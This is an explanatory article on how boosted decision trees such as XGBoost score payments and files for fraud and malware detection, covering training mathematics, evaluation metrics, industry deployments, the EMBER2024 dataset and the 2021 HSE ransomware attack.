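# Boosted decision trees in fraud and malware detection: why they are used and how attackers get past them

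## How do boosted trees decide that a payment is fraudulent or a file is malicious?

Boosted decision trees are a machine-learning method that scores each case by adding up the outputs of many small decision trees, each trained to correct the errors in the combined output of the trees before it. A case is a payment, claim or application in fraud detection, and a file in malware detection. The model works from a list of numbers, called features, that describe the case. These might include the amount of a payment and the age of the account behind it, or the size of a file and the system functions it calls.

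Banks, payment firms, public agencies and antivirus makers use such scores to choose what to stop. The operator sets an alert threshold and blocks or investigates anything that scores above it. A training program derives the rules behind the score from past cases already labeled, for example, as "fraud" or "genuine". Attackers want to stay below the threshold, and their options for doing so depend a good deal on how the score is calculated.

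The method comes from the statistician Jerome Friedman's work on gradient boosting. *XGBoost* (Chen and Guestrin, 2016) describes the free software of the same name, which is now one of the standard tools for applying the method. LightGBM is the best-known alternative. The formulas below are XGBoost's.

### One tree, then a sum of trees

A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no tests. Each test compares one feature with a fixed value, called the split point, such as whether a payment is above 200. The answer determines which branch the case follows, and the branch leads either to another test or to a leaf, which holds a number. This number is a score rather than a verdict, so the model can add the outputs of several trees.

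One tree on its own is usually too weak for practical use, according to XGBoost's *Introduction to Boosted Trees*, the software's official tutorial. The model therefore sums the outputs of K trees:

score(x) = base score + f₁(x) + f₂(x) + … + f_K(x)

Here x is the list of features, and f₁(x) is the number in the leaf where x lands in the first tree. K, the number of trees, is often in the hundreds. Chen and Guestrin grew 500 trees in some of their speed comparisons, with up to eight tests between the top of a tree and a leaf. A random forest, an older method, also combines the outputs of many trees in the same form and differs only in how training produces the trees.

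For a yes-or-no question such as "is this fraud?", the score is in log-odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the probability of fraud. A score of 0 means a probability of 0.5, a positive score means that fraud is more likely than not, and the formula p = 1/(1 + e^(−score)) converts a score to a probability. The base score is the score before any tree contributes. XGBoost has estimated it automatically from the training labels since version 2.0, according to the *Intercept* page of its manual.

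### Three trees and one payment

This worked example uses a made-up model with three trees, each with a single test. The model's base score is −1.0, which corresponds to a fraud probability of 0.269. The model scores a payment of 240 from an account that was opened 10 days ago and has made 5 payments in the last hour.

| Tree | Test | If yes | If no | This payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amount above 200? | +0.9 | −0.6 | +0.9 |
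| 2 | Account under 30 days old? | +0.8 | −0.7 | +0.8 |
| 3 | More than 3 payments in the last hour? | +1.1 | −0.5 | +1.1 |

The sum is −1.0 + 0.9 + 0.8 + 1.1 = 1.8, which gives a probability of 1/(1 + e^(−1.8)) = 0.858. With an alert threshold of 0.5, the operator blocks the payment. A payment of 60 from a two-year-old account with one recent payment would land in the other leaf of every tree. It would score −2.8, a probability of 0.057, and go through.

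If only the amount of the first payment changes, the score is still 1.8 at 900 and at 200.01, because every amount above 200 falls into the same leaf. At exactly 200, the first tree's output switches from +0.9 to −0.6, so the score drops by 1.5 to 0.3, or a probability of 0.574. No amount gives a score between 0.3 and 1.8, because the score changes only at split points.

A real model has far more steps, many of them tiny, but its score is still flat between them. The standard way to fool an image classifier is to follow the slope of its score as the pixels change. Boosted trees give attackers no slope to follow, so attacks on them have to search in some other way.

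### Where the numbers in the leaves come from

Training needs a loss, a measure of how wrong the current score is for each past case. For yes-or-no labels, this is usually the logistic loss, which is −ln(p) for a fraudulent payment and −ln(1 − p) for a genuine one, where p is the model's predicted probability of fraud. The loss is close to zero when the model gives the true label a high probability, and it grows without limit as that probability approaches zero.

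Finding the best set of trees all at once is intractable, so the program fixes the trees it already has and adds one more. For each training case i it computes two numbers. The first, gᵢ, is the derivative of the loss with respect to the current score: it gives the direction in which the score should move and how urgently. The second, hᵢ, is the second derivative, which gives the curvature of the loss. Mitchell, Adinets and colleagues (2018), in *XGBoost*, a paper on training with graphics processors, write both out for the logistic loss:

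gᵢ = pᵢ − yᵢ and hᵢ = pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)

where yᵢ is 1 for fraud and 0 for a genuine payment. A fraud case that the model rates at 0.1 has a g of −0.9, a strong pull upwards. One that it already rates at 0.95 has a g of −0.05 and hardly matters to the next tree. (These derivatives concern changes in the score. They exist even though the score itself has no slope with respect to the amount or the account's age.)

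Suppose the new tree's structure is settled and the only open matter is which number to put in a given leaf. Write G for the sum of g over the training cases in that leaf and H for the sum of h. Approximating the loss by a parabola, the leaf's share of the total loss changes by Gw + ½(H + λ)w² if the leaf adds w to the score. That expression has its minimum at

w = −G / (H + λ)

This is XGBoost's leaf weight. The symbol λ (lambda) is a penalty on large weights, which the operator chooses, and it has the most effect in small leaves. For example, if a leaf contains only one payment, which is fraudulent, and the model's score is still at the base of −1.0, the leaf's weight is 3.72 without the penalty and 0.61 with λ = 1.

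The structure of the tree comes from the same quantities. Starting from a single leaf, the program considers splitting it in two and calculates how much the split would reduce the loss:

gain = ½ [ G_L²/(H_L + λ) + G_R²/(H_R + λ) − (G_L + G_R)²/(H_L + H_R + λ) ] − γ

G_L and H_L are sums over the cases that would go left, and G_R and H_R are sums over those that would go right. The first two terms in the bracket measure how well the two new leaves would do, and the third measures how well the old leaf does without a split. γ (gamma) is a fixed penalty for each extra leaf. If the gain is negative, the split isn't worth making. The program computes the gain for every candidate split point on every feature, chooses the split with the highest gain, and repeats the search inside each new leaf.

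Forty invented payments, 11 of them fraudulent, reproduce the first tree of the example. That share of fraud gives log-odds of about −1.0, which is the base score. Eight of the 16 payments above 200 are fraudulent, as are 3 of the 24 at or below 200. Every payment starts with p = 0.269, so g is −0.731 for each fraudulent payment and +0.269 for each genuine one, and h is 0.197 for all of them. For the payments above 200, G is −3.70 and H is 3.15, so with λ = 1 the leaf weight is 3.70/4.15, or about +0.9. For the rest, G is 3.45 and H is 4.72, so the weight is about −0.6. The gain of the split is 2.69 minus γ.

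Each new tree corrects errors left by the ones before it. After adding the first tree, the program recomputes every g. A fraud above 200 now has a probability of 0.475, and its g has shrunk from −0.731 to −0.525. The predictions for the 3 frauds at or below 200 have got worse, with their probability falling to 0.168 and their g now at −0.832. These 3 therefore have the most influence on the second tree, which can split on whatever sets them apart, such as a new account.

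In practice the program multiplies each new tree's weights by a small factor before adding them, a step called shrinkage. Chen and Guestrin used 0.1 in their experiments. At that setting the first tree would contribute +0.09 or −0.06, and later trees would make the rest of the correction. Many small corrections tend to generalise better to new cases than a few large ones. As a second precaution, the program can let each tree use only a random selection of the features. This slightly lowered accuracy on one of Chen and Guestrin's datasets and slightly raised it on another.

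The tutorial acknowledges that the search can miss a pattern that shows up only when two features combine, because it adds one split at a time and considers one feature at a time. These are edge cases, and the approach usually works well.

### Missing values

Real records have missing values. A new customer has no payment history, and a damaged file may lack a header field. Many methods need someone to fill in these values before training. XGBoost instead gives every test in every tree a default direction, left or right, for records that lack the feature being tested.

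The program learns from the data which way to send cases with a missing value. For each candidate split, it calculates the gain once with all of those cases on the right and once with all of them on the left, and keeps whichever gives the larger gain. So if fraudsters in the training data left a field empty more often than honest customers did, an empty field will tend to raise the score.

The same technique saves time, because the program scans only the values that are present. Chen and Guestrin tested it on a sample of insurance claims from a dataset with 4,227 columns, where most of the gaps came from the way categories had been turned into numbers. It ran more than 50 times faster than a version that scanned every entry.

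Some storage formats save space by leaving out zeros. XGBoost's trees treat those zeros as missing values, but treat a 0 in an ordinary table like any other number. The same data can therefore give different results in the two formats, according to XGBoost's *Frequently Asked Questions*.

### Training on billions of rows

Sorting is the slowest part of growing a tree. To test every split point on a feature, the program has to go through the cases in order of that feature, and a large payment firm has many cases. Chen and Guestrin's system sorts each feature's values once, before training, and stores them in compressed blocks that every tree reuses. The program can then calculate the gain of every possible split on a feature in a single pass over its sorted values.

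For very large datasets, the program also avoids testing every value. It divides each feature's values into buckets and tests only the boundaries between them as split points. Chen and Guestrin developed a way to choose those boundaries when cases have different weights, and used h as the weight. Because h is largest at a probability of 0.5, the boundaries are closer together where the model's predictions are least certain. The current default, which XGBoost's *Tree Methods* describes as the fastest option, sets the buckets once, before the first tree, without using h. The exact search is still available but cannot run across several machines.

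The blocks don't have to fit in memory either. The program can keep them on disk and read ahead while it computes, and compression and a second disk made this fast enough to be practical. In Chen and Guestrin's test, one rented machine with 60 gigabytes of memory handled 1.7 billion online advertising records, more than a terabyte of data. In a separate test, a cluster of four smaller machines processed the same set.

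Graphics processors then cut training time. Mitchell and colleagues used eight graphics processors to train 500 rounds on 115 million flight records in 110 seconds. The same software took about 32 minutes on the machine's 64 ordinary processor cores. More recently, the XGBoost guide to training from external memory gives an example of training on a one-terabyte table, about 537 million rows by 512 features, on a single system with one graphics processor and one conventional processor. Version 3.3.0, announced in July (XGBoost, 2026), needs significantly less graphics memory to set up the buckets.

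### Measuring how well a model detects

The true positive rate is the share of bad cases that the model flags. The false positive rate is the share of good cases that it flags. Suppose 100 of 100,000 payments are fraudulent, and the model flags 80 of them along with 999 of the 99,900 genuine ones. Its true positive rate is 80% and its false positive rate is 1%.

Both rates depend on the alert threshold. A lower threshold catches more fraud but also stops more honest customers, so a true positive rate means little without the corresponding false positive rate. To compare models without choosing a threshold, researchers often plot one rate against the other at every threshold and report the area under the curve, or AUC. A perfect model has an AUC of 1, and random guessing gives 0.5.

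AUC can make a fraud model look better than it is. A false positive rate of 1% looks tiny on the plot, but in the example above it means that only 80 of the 1,079 flagged payments, or 7.4%, are fraudulent. This percentage is the model's precision. PR-AUC is the area under the precision-recall curve, which plots precision, instead of the false positive rate, against the true positive rate, also called recall. Random guessing gives a PR-AUC roughly equal to the share of fraud in the data, here 0.001, compared with an AUC of 0.5. PR-AUC is usually more informative than AUC for rare events.

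### The vocabulary of attacks

These measures show how well a model handles cases like those in its training data, but not how well it will do against someone who is trying to beat it. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, provides a standard vocabulary for that situation.

In an evasion attack, the attacker leaves the trained model unchanged and alters an input so that the model does not flag it. For example, a fraudster might split up a payment, or a malware author might pad a file.

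Poisoning takes place earlier, when the attacker plants or alters training data so that the model learns something the attacker wants. Some poisoning makes the model worse overall until it is useless. More selective versions change the verdict on a few chosen cases or install a backdoor, a pattern that later causes the model to approve any input containing it. The attacker's options depend heavily on whether they also control the labels. Anyone with an account can add payments to a bank's records, but the bank normally labels them as fraudulent or legitimate.

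Model extraction means building a copy of a model, either from its answers to a series of inputs or from the files in which a vendor ships it. Vassilev and colleagues point out that extraction is often a step towards another attack, since an attacker with a good copy can work out in private how to evade the original.

How hard it is to evade a model depends on what the attacker knows. A white-box attack assumes full knowledge of the model, which for boosted trees means every split point and leaf weight. Few outsiders have that knowledge, and researchers study white-box attacks mainly to find out how a model holds up against the worst possible opponent. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only submit inputs and observe the outputs. This is much easier when the output is a numerical score, because the attacker can see whether a small change helped, than when it is only "approved" or "declined".

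Many realistic attackers fall somewhere between the two. For instance, they may know roughly which features a fraud model uses without knowing its trees. One common approach is to train a stand-in for the real model, called a surrogate, find inputs that fool it, and try them on the target. Vassilev and colleagues use the term transferability for attacks carrying over from one model to another. They attribute it in part to different models trained for the same task often learning similar boundaries between good and bad.

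## Why are boosted trees used for this work, and where are they known to run?

Boosted trees are used in fraud and malware detection mostly for practical reasons. The data come in tables with missing values, decisions have to be made in a fraction of a second, and someone may later have to explain them to a customer. Accuracy was also a strong reason for a long time. It is still a reason to use boosted trees on large datasets, but neural networks are now about as accurate on many others. Stripe, one of the few payment firms to describe its fraud detector in any detail, has stopped using boosted trees altogether.

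### Why trees are convenient

A payment record mixes amounts, dates, country codes, yes-or-no flags and counts, such as the number of payments on a card in the last hour. These columns share no unit and, unlike the pixels of an image, have no natural order. Trees work without a shared unit or order because each test compares a single column with a split point. Converting an amount from euros to cents changes the split point but not the decisions. The same columns usually need rescaling before a neural network can learn from them.

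Missing values are common too. IEEE-CIS, a public dataset of about 590,000 online payments, has identity information for only about a quarter of them. XGBoost can still handle the others because each split in its trees has a default direction for missing values. *Validation-Stage Combinatorial Fusion Analysis for Imbalanced Credit-Card Fraud Detection* (2026) compared several models on this dataset, where 3.5% of payments are fraudulent. LightGBM had the highest AUC and PR-AUC of any single model, and XGBoost had the highest F1, a score that combines precision and recall. TabNet, a neural network designed for tables, beat the linear models but not the boosted trees.

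Fraud is usually rarer than that. At Stripe, about 1 in 1,000 payments is fraudulent, according to the company's *How we built it*, an engineer's account of its fraud detector, Radar. A model could be right 99.9% of the time on such data by approving everything. The usual remedy is to give each fraud more weight in training. *Toward Auditable Fraud Detection* (2026) set that weight to the number of legitimate payments per fraudulent one. At Stripe's rate, each fraud would count 999 times, giving the fraudulent and legitimate payments equal total weight. This inflates the predicted probabilities. A payment with a true fraud probability of 0.001 would score about 0.5, so the operator has to choose the alert threshold with that in mind. Neural networks can be weighted the same way, so the rarity of fraud is a weak reason to prefer trees.

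Speed is a better reason. The model in *Toward Auditable Fraud Detection* has 300 trees with at most six tests on any path, so a score takes at most 1,800 comparisons and a sum. *Who Audits the Auditor?* (2026) measured 1.2 milliseconds for a LightGBM fraud score and 23.4 milliseconds for the complete request and reply. It also reports that neural networks are 10 to 100 times slower. But Radar now runs on a neural network, assesses more than 1,000 characteristics of each payment and decides in under 100 milliseconds, which is fast enough for a checkout page. Small, fast models matter more on a customer's own computer, where antivirus software has to share memory and processor time with other programs. Elastic's malware models are roughly 5 megabytes, according to the company's *Machine learning for cybersecurity*.

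Boosted trees also take little compute to train, so firms can update their models often. *SR-Fraud* (2026), a study of payment fraud, retrained its comparison model every month to imitate production practice, using CatBoost, the third of the widely used packages for boosted trees. Elastic updates its Windows and macOS malware models monthly, according to a reply on its support forum (*How often does Elastic Defend integration auto update signatures*). *From Data to Deployment*, by the security company CrowdStrike, describes an automated pipeline that has cut the company's model training to one day.

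Building and releasing a boosted-tree model takes more than computing time. In 2020, American Express expected to build and release a new boosted-tree fraud model in about three months, but it took nearly a year, according to Tech Brew's *Amex's Fraud Detection AI Was Ready to Go Live. Then Covid Hit* (2021). The pandemic had changed how customers shopped, and a shortage of cloud capacity meant that testing a single idea could take as long as a month. At Stripe's scale, the trees became the bottleneck, and removing XGBoost cut Radar's training time by more than 85%, to under two hours.

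People can also break a tree model's score down by feature. The common tool is SHAP (Shapley additive explanations), which takes the difference between one case's score and the average score over a set of reference cases, and divides it among the features. The first tree in the earlier example gave +0.9 to 16 of the forty training payments and −0.6 to the other 24. Those outputs average zero, so SHAP attributes the full +0.9 for a payment of 240 to its amount. When one path tests several features, SHAP averages each feature's effect over all the orders in which the features could become known. For many kinds of model, software can only estimate that average. For trees, a version called TreeSHAP calculates it exactly by following the branches, and in *Who Audits the Auditor?* an explanation took 18.5 milliseconds.

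*Toward Auditable Fraud Detection* used TreeSHAP to check which new features were worth having. The count of distinct senders had an average contribution of 0.40, while none of the model's 64 columns derived automatically from the payment network averaged more than 0.013. This is useful for a fraud team because the count is easy to understand, unlike the 64 columns.

This kind of explanation describes the model's arithmetic, which may not satisfy the person asking. Elastic concedes that telling an analyst a file is malicious because of its imports and randomness doesn't really explain anything. Fraud analysts often want to know why two similar payments received different scores, and *A Controlled LLM Workflow for Evidence-Grounded Diagnosis of Risk Score Differences* (2026) points out that current methods do little to help them find out.

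### Accuracy against neural networks

*TabArena* (2025) introduced a public leaderboard for models that work on tables. It found that boosted trees were still among the strongest, but conventional neural networks had caught up when researchers gave them more computing time and combined several versions. Tabular foundation models, a newer kind of model, did best on small datasets.

A tabular foundation model is a neural network trained once on a very large number of tables, which users then apply to their own data without further training. The user supplies a table of labeled past cases along with a new case, and the network predicts the new case's label by relating that case to the past ones. The best known is TabPFN, which the company Prior Labs trains entirely on artificial tables.

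In May Prior Labs released a third version of TabPFN that can handle a million rows. On TabArena's 51 datasets, it won about 80% of its comparisons with tuned combinations of XGBoost, LightGBM or CatBoost models, according to the company's own report, *TabPFN-3* (2026). TabArena's datasets have at most 100,000 rows, so Prior Labs also assembled 13 larger ones. The model outperformed boosted trees on those too, even when the trees had been tuned for eight hours.

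*Beyond IID* (2026), a broader test a month later, compared 11 models on 142 datasets and came to a different conclusion about large data. Foundation models did well up to 100,000 training rows, and across the whole collection they were significantly better than everything else on half the datasets. On the 22 datasets above 100,000 rows, tuned trees and conventional neural networks were clearly better. TabPFN-3, added for an extra analysis of these large datasets, also fell far behind.

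Several people who worked on *Beyond IID* are employed by Prior Labs, and two of them helped build TabPFN-3, so they had no commercial reason to find this. The two tests used different datasets, and Prior Labs limited its own to tables with at most 200 features, which may explain some of the disagreement. I trust the larger, less favourable test more.

Dataset size matters for fraud detection because both tests stop at a million records, while American Express and PayPal train on far more. Foundation models also did badly when the test cases came from groups missing from the training data, such as a new country. A payment firm faces this problem whenever it enters a new market.

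*Beyond IID* uses fraud to show how the choice of test data can mislead. An investigator reviewing old payments can reasonably test a model on a random sample of them, but a bank that wants to stop next month's fraud has to train on earlier payments and test on later ones. Otherwise, payments from one fraud campaign can land in both the training and the test data, which makes the model look better than it will be in use. The IEEE-CIS comparison split its data to keep the fraud rate equal in each part, rather than by date, so its scores are probably somewhat too high for every model.

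Smaller comparisons of TabPFN with boosted trees have mixed results. TabPFN-3 had a higher average AUC than CatBoost on 13 of 14 loan-default datasets in *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (2026), the closest of these studies to fraud. TabPFN averaged 0.854 on 49 datasets, against 0.828 for XGBoost, in *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026). But XGBoost scored higher than TabPFN-3 on two collections of intensive-care records (0.819 to 0.792 and 0.792 to 0.759) in *Tabular Foundation Models Are Effectively Shallow* (2026).

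Trees still need less computing power and memory to run. TabPFN-3 takes 0.1 to 3 milliseconds per case when it processes 100 cases at a time on a high-end graphics processor. With a million rows of past cases, its stored data take up about 7 gigabytes for each of the eight copies it runs by default, or about 56 gigabytes in all. Elastic's models are about a ten-thousandth of that size. TabPFN-3 also takes 1.08 seconds per case to produce a SHAP-style explanation on a table of 200,000 rows and 500 features.

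Prior Labs offers software that can get round this by training an ordinary tree model to imitate TabPFN-3 on one dataset. The tree model keeps most of the accuracy and runs on a conventional processor in under a millisecond. A bank that did this would use the foundation model in development but check live payments with trees, so an attacker would still have to get past a tree model.

### Payment firms

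American Express is the clearest documented user of boosted trees for fraud detection. Its researchers began exploring machine learning for card fraud in 2010, and the company introduced its first boosted-tree model in 2014. The older systems used logistic regression, a simpler method that multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results. Tech Brew reports that the new model was a 30% improvement but doesn't specify the measure. A successor called Gen X has more than 1,000 trees, and by January 2021 it covered all 112 million American Express cards. The team updated its model at least once a year. This account is more than five years old, so it may not describe what the company runs today.

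PayPal adopted boosted trees earlier and began moving to deep learning sooner. Hui Wang, then its vice president of data science, described the history in BigDATAwire's *PayPal Feeds the DL Beast with Huge Vault of Fraud Data* (2019). From about 2009 or 2010, the company invested in boosted trees and neural networks, and the accuracy of its automated detection rose by about 50%. Around 2016 or 2017 it turned to deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers, and gained another 10% to 20%. Wang said the older system improved little beyond 20 million data points, while deep learning kept improving with hundreds of millions. Since the older system also included neural networks, this comparison doesn't isolate the performance of boosted trees. Ramanathan's *Large Scale Machine Learning for Payment Fraud Prevention* also describes PayPal applying both gradient boosting and deep learning.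 Neither source gives a date when PayPal stopped using boosted trees.

Until mid-2022, Stripe's Radar combined an XGBoost model with a neural network. Stripe says the trees were good at memorising particular patterns and the network at generalising to unfamiliar ones. But XGBoost slowed down every experiment and did not work well with newer techniques the engineers wanted to use, such as transfer learning, in which a model reuses what it learned on another task.

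Removing XGBoost alone would have reduced recall by 1.5%, which Stripe considered unacceptable. Its engineers first redesigned the neural network as parallel branches whose outputs are added together, then dropped XGBoost once the new design could make up the loss. They then tried ten times as much training data and still saw significant gains. Stripe acknowledges that neural networks are harder to explain than simpler models, and it has had to build extra tools to show merchants why Radar declined a payment.

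Stripe has continued in this direction, and its Radar team is responsible for more than ten real-time deep learning models, according to the 2026 job listing *Machine Learning Engineer, Radar*. Stripe also trained a foundation model for payments on tens of billions of transactions and uses it in fraud detection, as Emily Sands, its head of data and AI, explained in The Cognitive Revolution's *Stripe's Payments Foundation Model*.

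The evidence on Ant Group, the Chinese company behind the payment service Alipay, is patchier. Some of Alipay's merchants have too few payments to train a usable fraud model. *Adapted tree boosting for Transfer Learning* (2020) proposes taking a boosted-tree model from a setting with more data and revising its trees for the new setting. The paper shows that Ant was working on boosted trees for a real fraud problem, but not that it deployed this method. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2018) tested a related method, which stacks tree ensembles in layers, in *Distributed Deep Forest and its Application to Automatic Detection of Cash-out Fraud*. They trained it on more than 100 million cases and reported lower losses than with the company's best deployed model.

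The newest paper, *Reconstructing Fraudulent Strategies in Online Payments via Interpretable Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), describes a 30-day trial on live payments at Ant International, a payments company that grew out of the same group. Adding artificial fraud sequences to the training data helped two production detectors catch 393 more fraudulent payments and prevent a further $9,738 in losses. The paper calls the detectors Model-1 and Model-2 and does not say whether they are trees or another kind of model.

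Claims that boosted trees are standard in the industry are much easier to find than reports of specific deployments. *A Controlled LLM Workflow for Evidence-Grounded Diagnosis of Risk Score Differences* says they are common because they process large volumes of payments quickly. The fraud-detection vendor Feedzai lists LightGBM among its preferred algorithms and reports a 12% improvement over a payment processor's existing model, though only in a trial. *XGBoost, LightGBM or CatBoost*, from the vendor Riskified, describes boosted trees as the usual choice for tabular data and compares the three packages on four fraud datasets. These claims are plausible and come from people in the industry, but they don't show what any particular bank uses, and banks rarely disclose it. When Tech Brew asked a group of financial institutions, all of them declined to say even when they had begun to research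 machine learning.

Public agencies have also used boosted trees. The Dutch city of Rotterdam scored welfare recipients with a boosted-tree model to decide whom to investigate.

### The Emotet outbreak and antivirus products since

Antivirus makers have been more open. The best-known account dates from February 2018 and concerns Emotet, a family of malware that originally stole banking details. At 12:46 a.m. on February 3, a new Emotet campaign reached its first target, a Windows 7 user in North Carolina. In the next half hour it tried to infect more than a thousand others. Microsoft said its antivirus software, then called Windows Defender AV, blocked every attempt.

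The first alarm came from a LightGBM model with only 20 trees, running on the user's own computer. Defender had emulated the file, meaning it simulated running the program without letting it touch the real system. The model's features came from the sequence of basic processor instructions the program carried out during emulation, so this was a form of dynamic analysis, which judges a file by its behaviour.

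When the small model, which had only 20 trees, gave the file a high probability of being malicious, Defender sent a fuller description to Microsoft's servers for a final decision. The description covered the program's behaviour under emulation, its size, how random its contents looked, and fingerprints that match similar files as well as identical ones. About 30 larger models, some with millions of features, evaluated it in parallel, and at least nine flagged the file. Microsoft's system combined their outputs with information about the file's reputation and lists of known safe software, then sent the computer an instruction to block it. The whole process took a fraction of a second.

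Defender also uploaded a copy of the file within a minute. Neural networks on Microsoft's servers examined the whole file and identified it as a variant of Emotet, but the block was already in place by then.

The case shows a boosted-tree model doing useful work in a product that hundreds of millions of people had. But it is a single success, nearly nine years old, that the vendor selected and described itself. Microsoft's more recent documentation, from July 2025, describes the same broad arrangement. Small models on the computer give a verdict within milliseconds, and servers run a larger set that includes monotonic models and stacked ensembles. Deep neural networks examine full files and the behaviour of suspicious programs in an isolated environment. The documentation does not name boosted trees, and neither does an older account of how Microsoft trained Defender's models, which mentions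 daily training on about 100 million rows with 190,000 features each. Defender may well still use boosted trees, but the public record no longer establishes that it does.

Around the time of the 2020 US election campaign, Elastic described its MalwareScore as three boosted-tree models, one each for Windows programs, Office documents with macros, and macOS programs. It had trained recent versions of the Windows model on more than 150 million files. Elastic chose boosted trees because they had a high detection rate at a low false positive rate and amounted to a long series of if-then statements. Its later *Automating the Security Protections rapid response to malware* reports a true positive rate between 97.9% and 99%, with 99.8% of harmless files passing. Elastic backs up the model with lists of known good and bad files, which it can change much faster than it can retrain the model.

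CrowdStrike (2019) described using boosted trees with thousands of features to classify files as malware or clean. Its engineers used SHAP to check whether features they had designed for a new malware family were working. By March 2025, the company had also published a method for keeping its XGBoost malware models consistent between releases.

A retrained model can flag a harmless file that the previous version passed, which CrowdStrike calls a surprise false positive. These errors especially annoy customers because they have often used the program for months. The method adds a penalty during training when the new model ranks files in a different order from the old one. In the smaller of two experiments, surprise false positives fell from 32 to 26, and the model lost only 7 of 28,111 correct detections. In the larger experiment, they fell from 59 to 53. These gains are modest, but the work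 is good evidence that XGBoost still mattered to a major vendor well after the Emotet case. CrowdStrike is also exploring alternatives, and its *AI & Machine Learning* page lists research on transformers (the type of neural network behind chatbots) that read a file's raw bytes.

### What EMBER records about a file

Vendors keep their training data private, so most academic work on malware detection relies on public datasets. The security company Endgame, now part of Elastic, supported the release of the first EMBER dataset in 2018, and more than 600 publications have cited it. EMBER contains lists of numbers that describe programs, but not the programs themselves, along with labels and a LightGBM model for comparison.

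Joyce, Zak and colleagues (2025), in *EMBER2024*, introduced a new edition with 2,568 numbers per file. All of them come from static analysis, which examines a file without running it. They cover several aspects of a Windows program:

- **Raw contents.** EMBER records the file's size, how often each of the 256 possible byte values occurs, and how random the bytes look in different parts of the file. Compressed or encrypted code looks very random, and malware authors often use both to hide what a program does.
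- **Readable text.** The software looks for 76 strings or patterns that may hint at a program's behaviour, along with general statistics about its text.
- **Structure.** A Windows program begins with headers that tell the system how to load it. EMBER records their fields, the sizes and names of the file's sections, and the functions that the program borrows from Windows or offers to other programs.
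- **Origin.** Some features describe the tools that built the program and its digital signature, including whether the signer vouched for itself.
- **Irregularities.** Another 88 features count errors and warnings that appear when software tries to read the file's structure. Malware often produces them, because its authors tend to alter files after building them.

Many of these numbers describe properties of a file that have little to do with what it does. A developer can change a program's size or add text without changing how the program works, which is why EMBER's features have been useful to researchers who study evasion. Most of the structural features don't apply to Android, Linux and PDF files, and the model uses only 696 numbers for them.

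### EMBER2024 and the files that every product missed

EMBER2024 covers about 3.2 million files first submitted between September 2023 and December 2024 to VirusTotal, a website that scans files with around 70 antivirus products. Joyce and colleagues counted a file as malicious if at least five unrelated products flagged it, and as harmless if none did on a scan at least 30 days after it first appeared. They discarded everything in between. The dataset has equal numbers of malicious and harmless files.

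Joyce and colleagues split the files by date, as a fair test of a detector requires, training on the first 52 weeks and testing on the last 12. They trained a LightGBM model with 500 trees of up to 64 leaves each. At a false positive rate of 1%, it detected 94.48% of the malware in the test set. The paper gives two values for the model's AUC, 0.9949 and 0.9969, so the detection rate is the safer number to quote. They did not tune the model and expect others could do better.

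Such a score does not show how a commercial product would perform. A product combines a model with reputation data, lists of known files and often a view of the program's behaviour, as in the Emotet case. But it also encounters the ambiguous files that EMBER2024 leaves out, and it needs a lower false positive rate. A 1% rate would be intolerable on most computers, and Joyce and colleagues note that many uses require less than 0.1%. Elastic's higher detection rates were measured on different files at a different threshold, so they don't show whether its product is better than the EMBER2024 model.

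The dataset includes a separate challenge set of 6,315 malicious files that none of VirusTotal's antivirus products flagged at first, but at least five flagged later. The researchers tested the model on these files mixed with the harmless files from the test set. The table gives results for the model trained on all file types. Its last column, calculated from the dataset's file counts, is the share of malware in each challenge test.

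| Files | PR-AUC, ordinary test | PR-AUC, challenge test | Malware in challenge test |
|---|---|---|---|
| All types | 0.9971 | 0.5722 | 2.0% |
| Windows, 32-bit | 0.9983 | 0.6526 | 1.8% |
| Windows, 64-bit | 0.9985 | 0.3214 | 1.3% |
| Windows, .NET | 0.9968 | 0.7940 | 2.6% |
| Android | 0.9737 | 0.7644 | 1.1% |
| Linux | 0.9902 | 0.5200 | 11.4% |
| PDF | 0.9901 | 0.6145 | 11.8% |

Some of the drop in PR-AUC from 0.9971 to 0.5722 occurs because malware makes up half of the ordinary test but only 2% of the challenge test. PR-AUC falls as malware becomes rarer, even if the malware is no more evasive.

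Another experiment in the paper helps separate the two effects. Joyce and colleagues took 2,709 malicious files from 75 malware families that were absent from the training data and mixed them with the same harmless files. Malware was even rarer in this test, at 0.9%, yet the model's PR-AUC was 0.8992. The challenge files are therefore much harder for the model than ordinary malware, and harder even than malware from new families. AUC shows little of this difficulty, since it is still 0.9542 on the challenge files.

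Training a model on only one file type doesn't reliably improve its challenge score for that type. Training only on 64-bit Windows programs raised the score for those files from 0.3214 to 0.4651. Training only on Android files lowered the Android score from 0.7644 to 0.2374, although that test has only 256 malicious files.

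## What happens when these models are wrong?

A fraud or malware detector can miss a real threat or block something legitimate, and the two errors usually hurt different people. How serious they are depends on what the detector's score controls. Engineers call a system safety-critical if its failure can kill or injure people, or seriously damage property or the environment. Aircraft controls and railway signals are standard examples.

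A card-fraud detector doesn't meet that definition, because its errors cost money and can leave a customer at a till with a card that doesn't work. A malware detector on a hospital's network comes closer, although several other things usually have to go wrong before a missed malicious file harms a patient.

### From a missed file to a hospital

The 2021 attack on Ireland's public health service, the Health Service Executive (HSE), began with a single file, according to PwC's *Conti cyber attack on the HSE* (2021), a review commissioned by the HSE's board. On March 16, an HSE employee received an email with a malicious Excel file attached, and opened the file two days later. The antivirus software on that computer had not received new signatures, the patterns it uses to recognise known malware, for more than a year.

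The attackers then had eight weeks inside the network. On March 31, according to The Irish Times, the antivirus software on the same computer detected two tools that ransomware groups often use, but it was in monitor mode and the HSE did not identify an incident. From May 7 the attackers took over HSE servers and broke into seven hospitals. One hospital warned the HSE about malicious activity on May 12, and the HSE's antivirus provider emailed about unhandled threats the next day. At 1 a.m. on May 14 the attackers ran their ransomware, which encrypts an organisation's files so that the attackers can demand money to unlock them.

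Medical staff lost access to patient records, clinical systems and laboratory systems, and many went back to pen and paper. The attackers released a decryption key within a week, but the HSE took until September 21 to recover all its servers and 1,075 of its 1,087 applications. Ireland's state auditor, the Comptroller and Auditor General, reports in *Financial impact of cyber security attack* (2022) that the HSE took 57 days to detect the attack and 130 days to recover, compared with averages of 207 and 70. The HSE's detection time was better than average only because ransomware makes an attack obvious to the victim.

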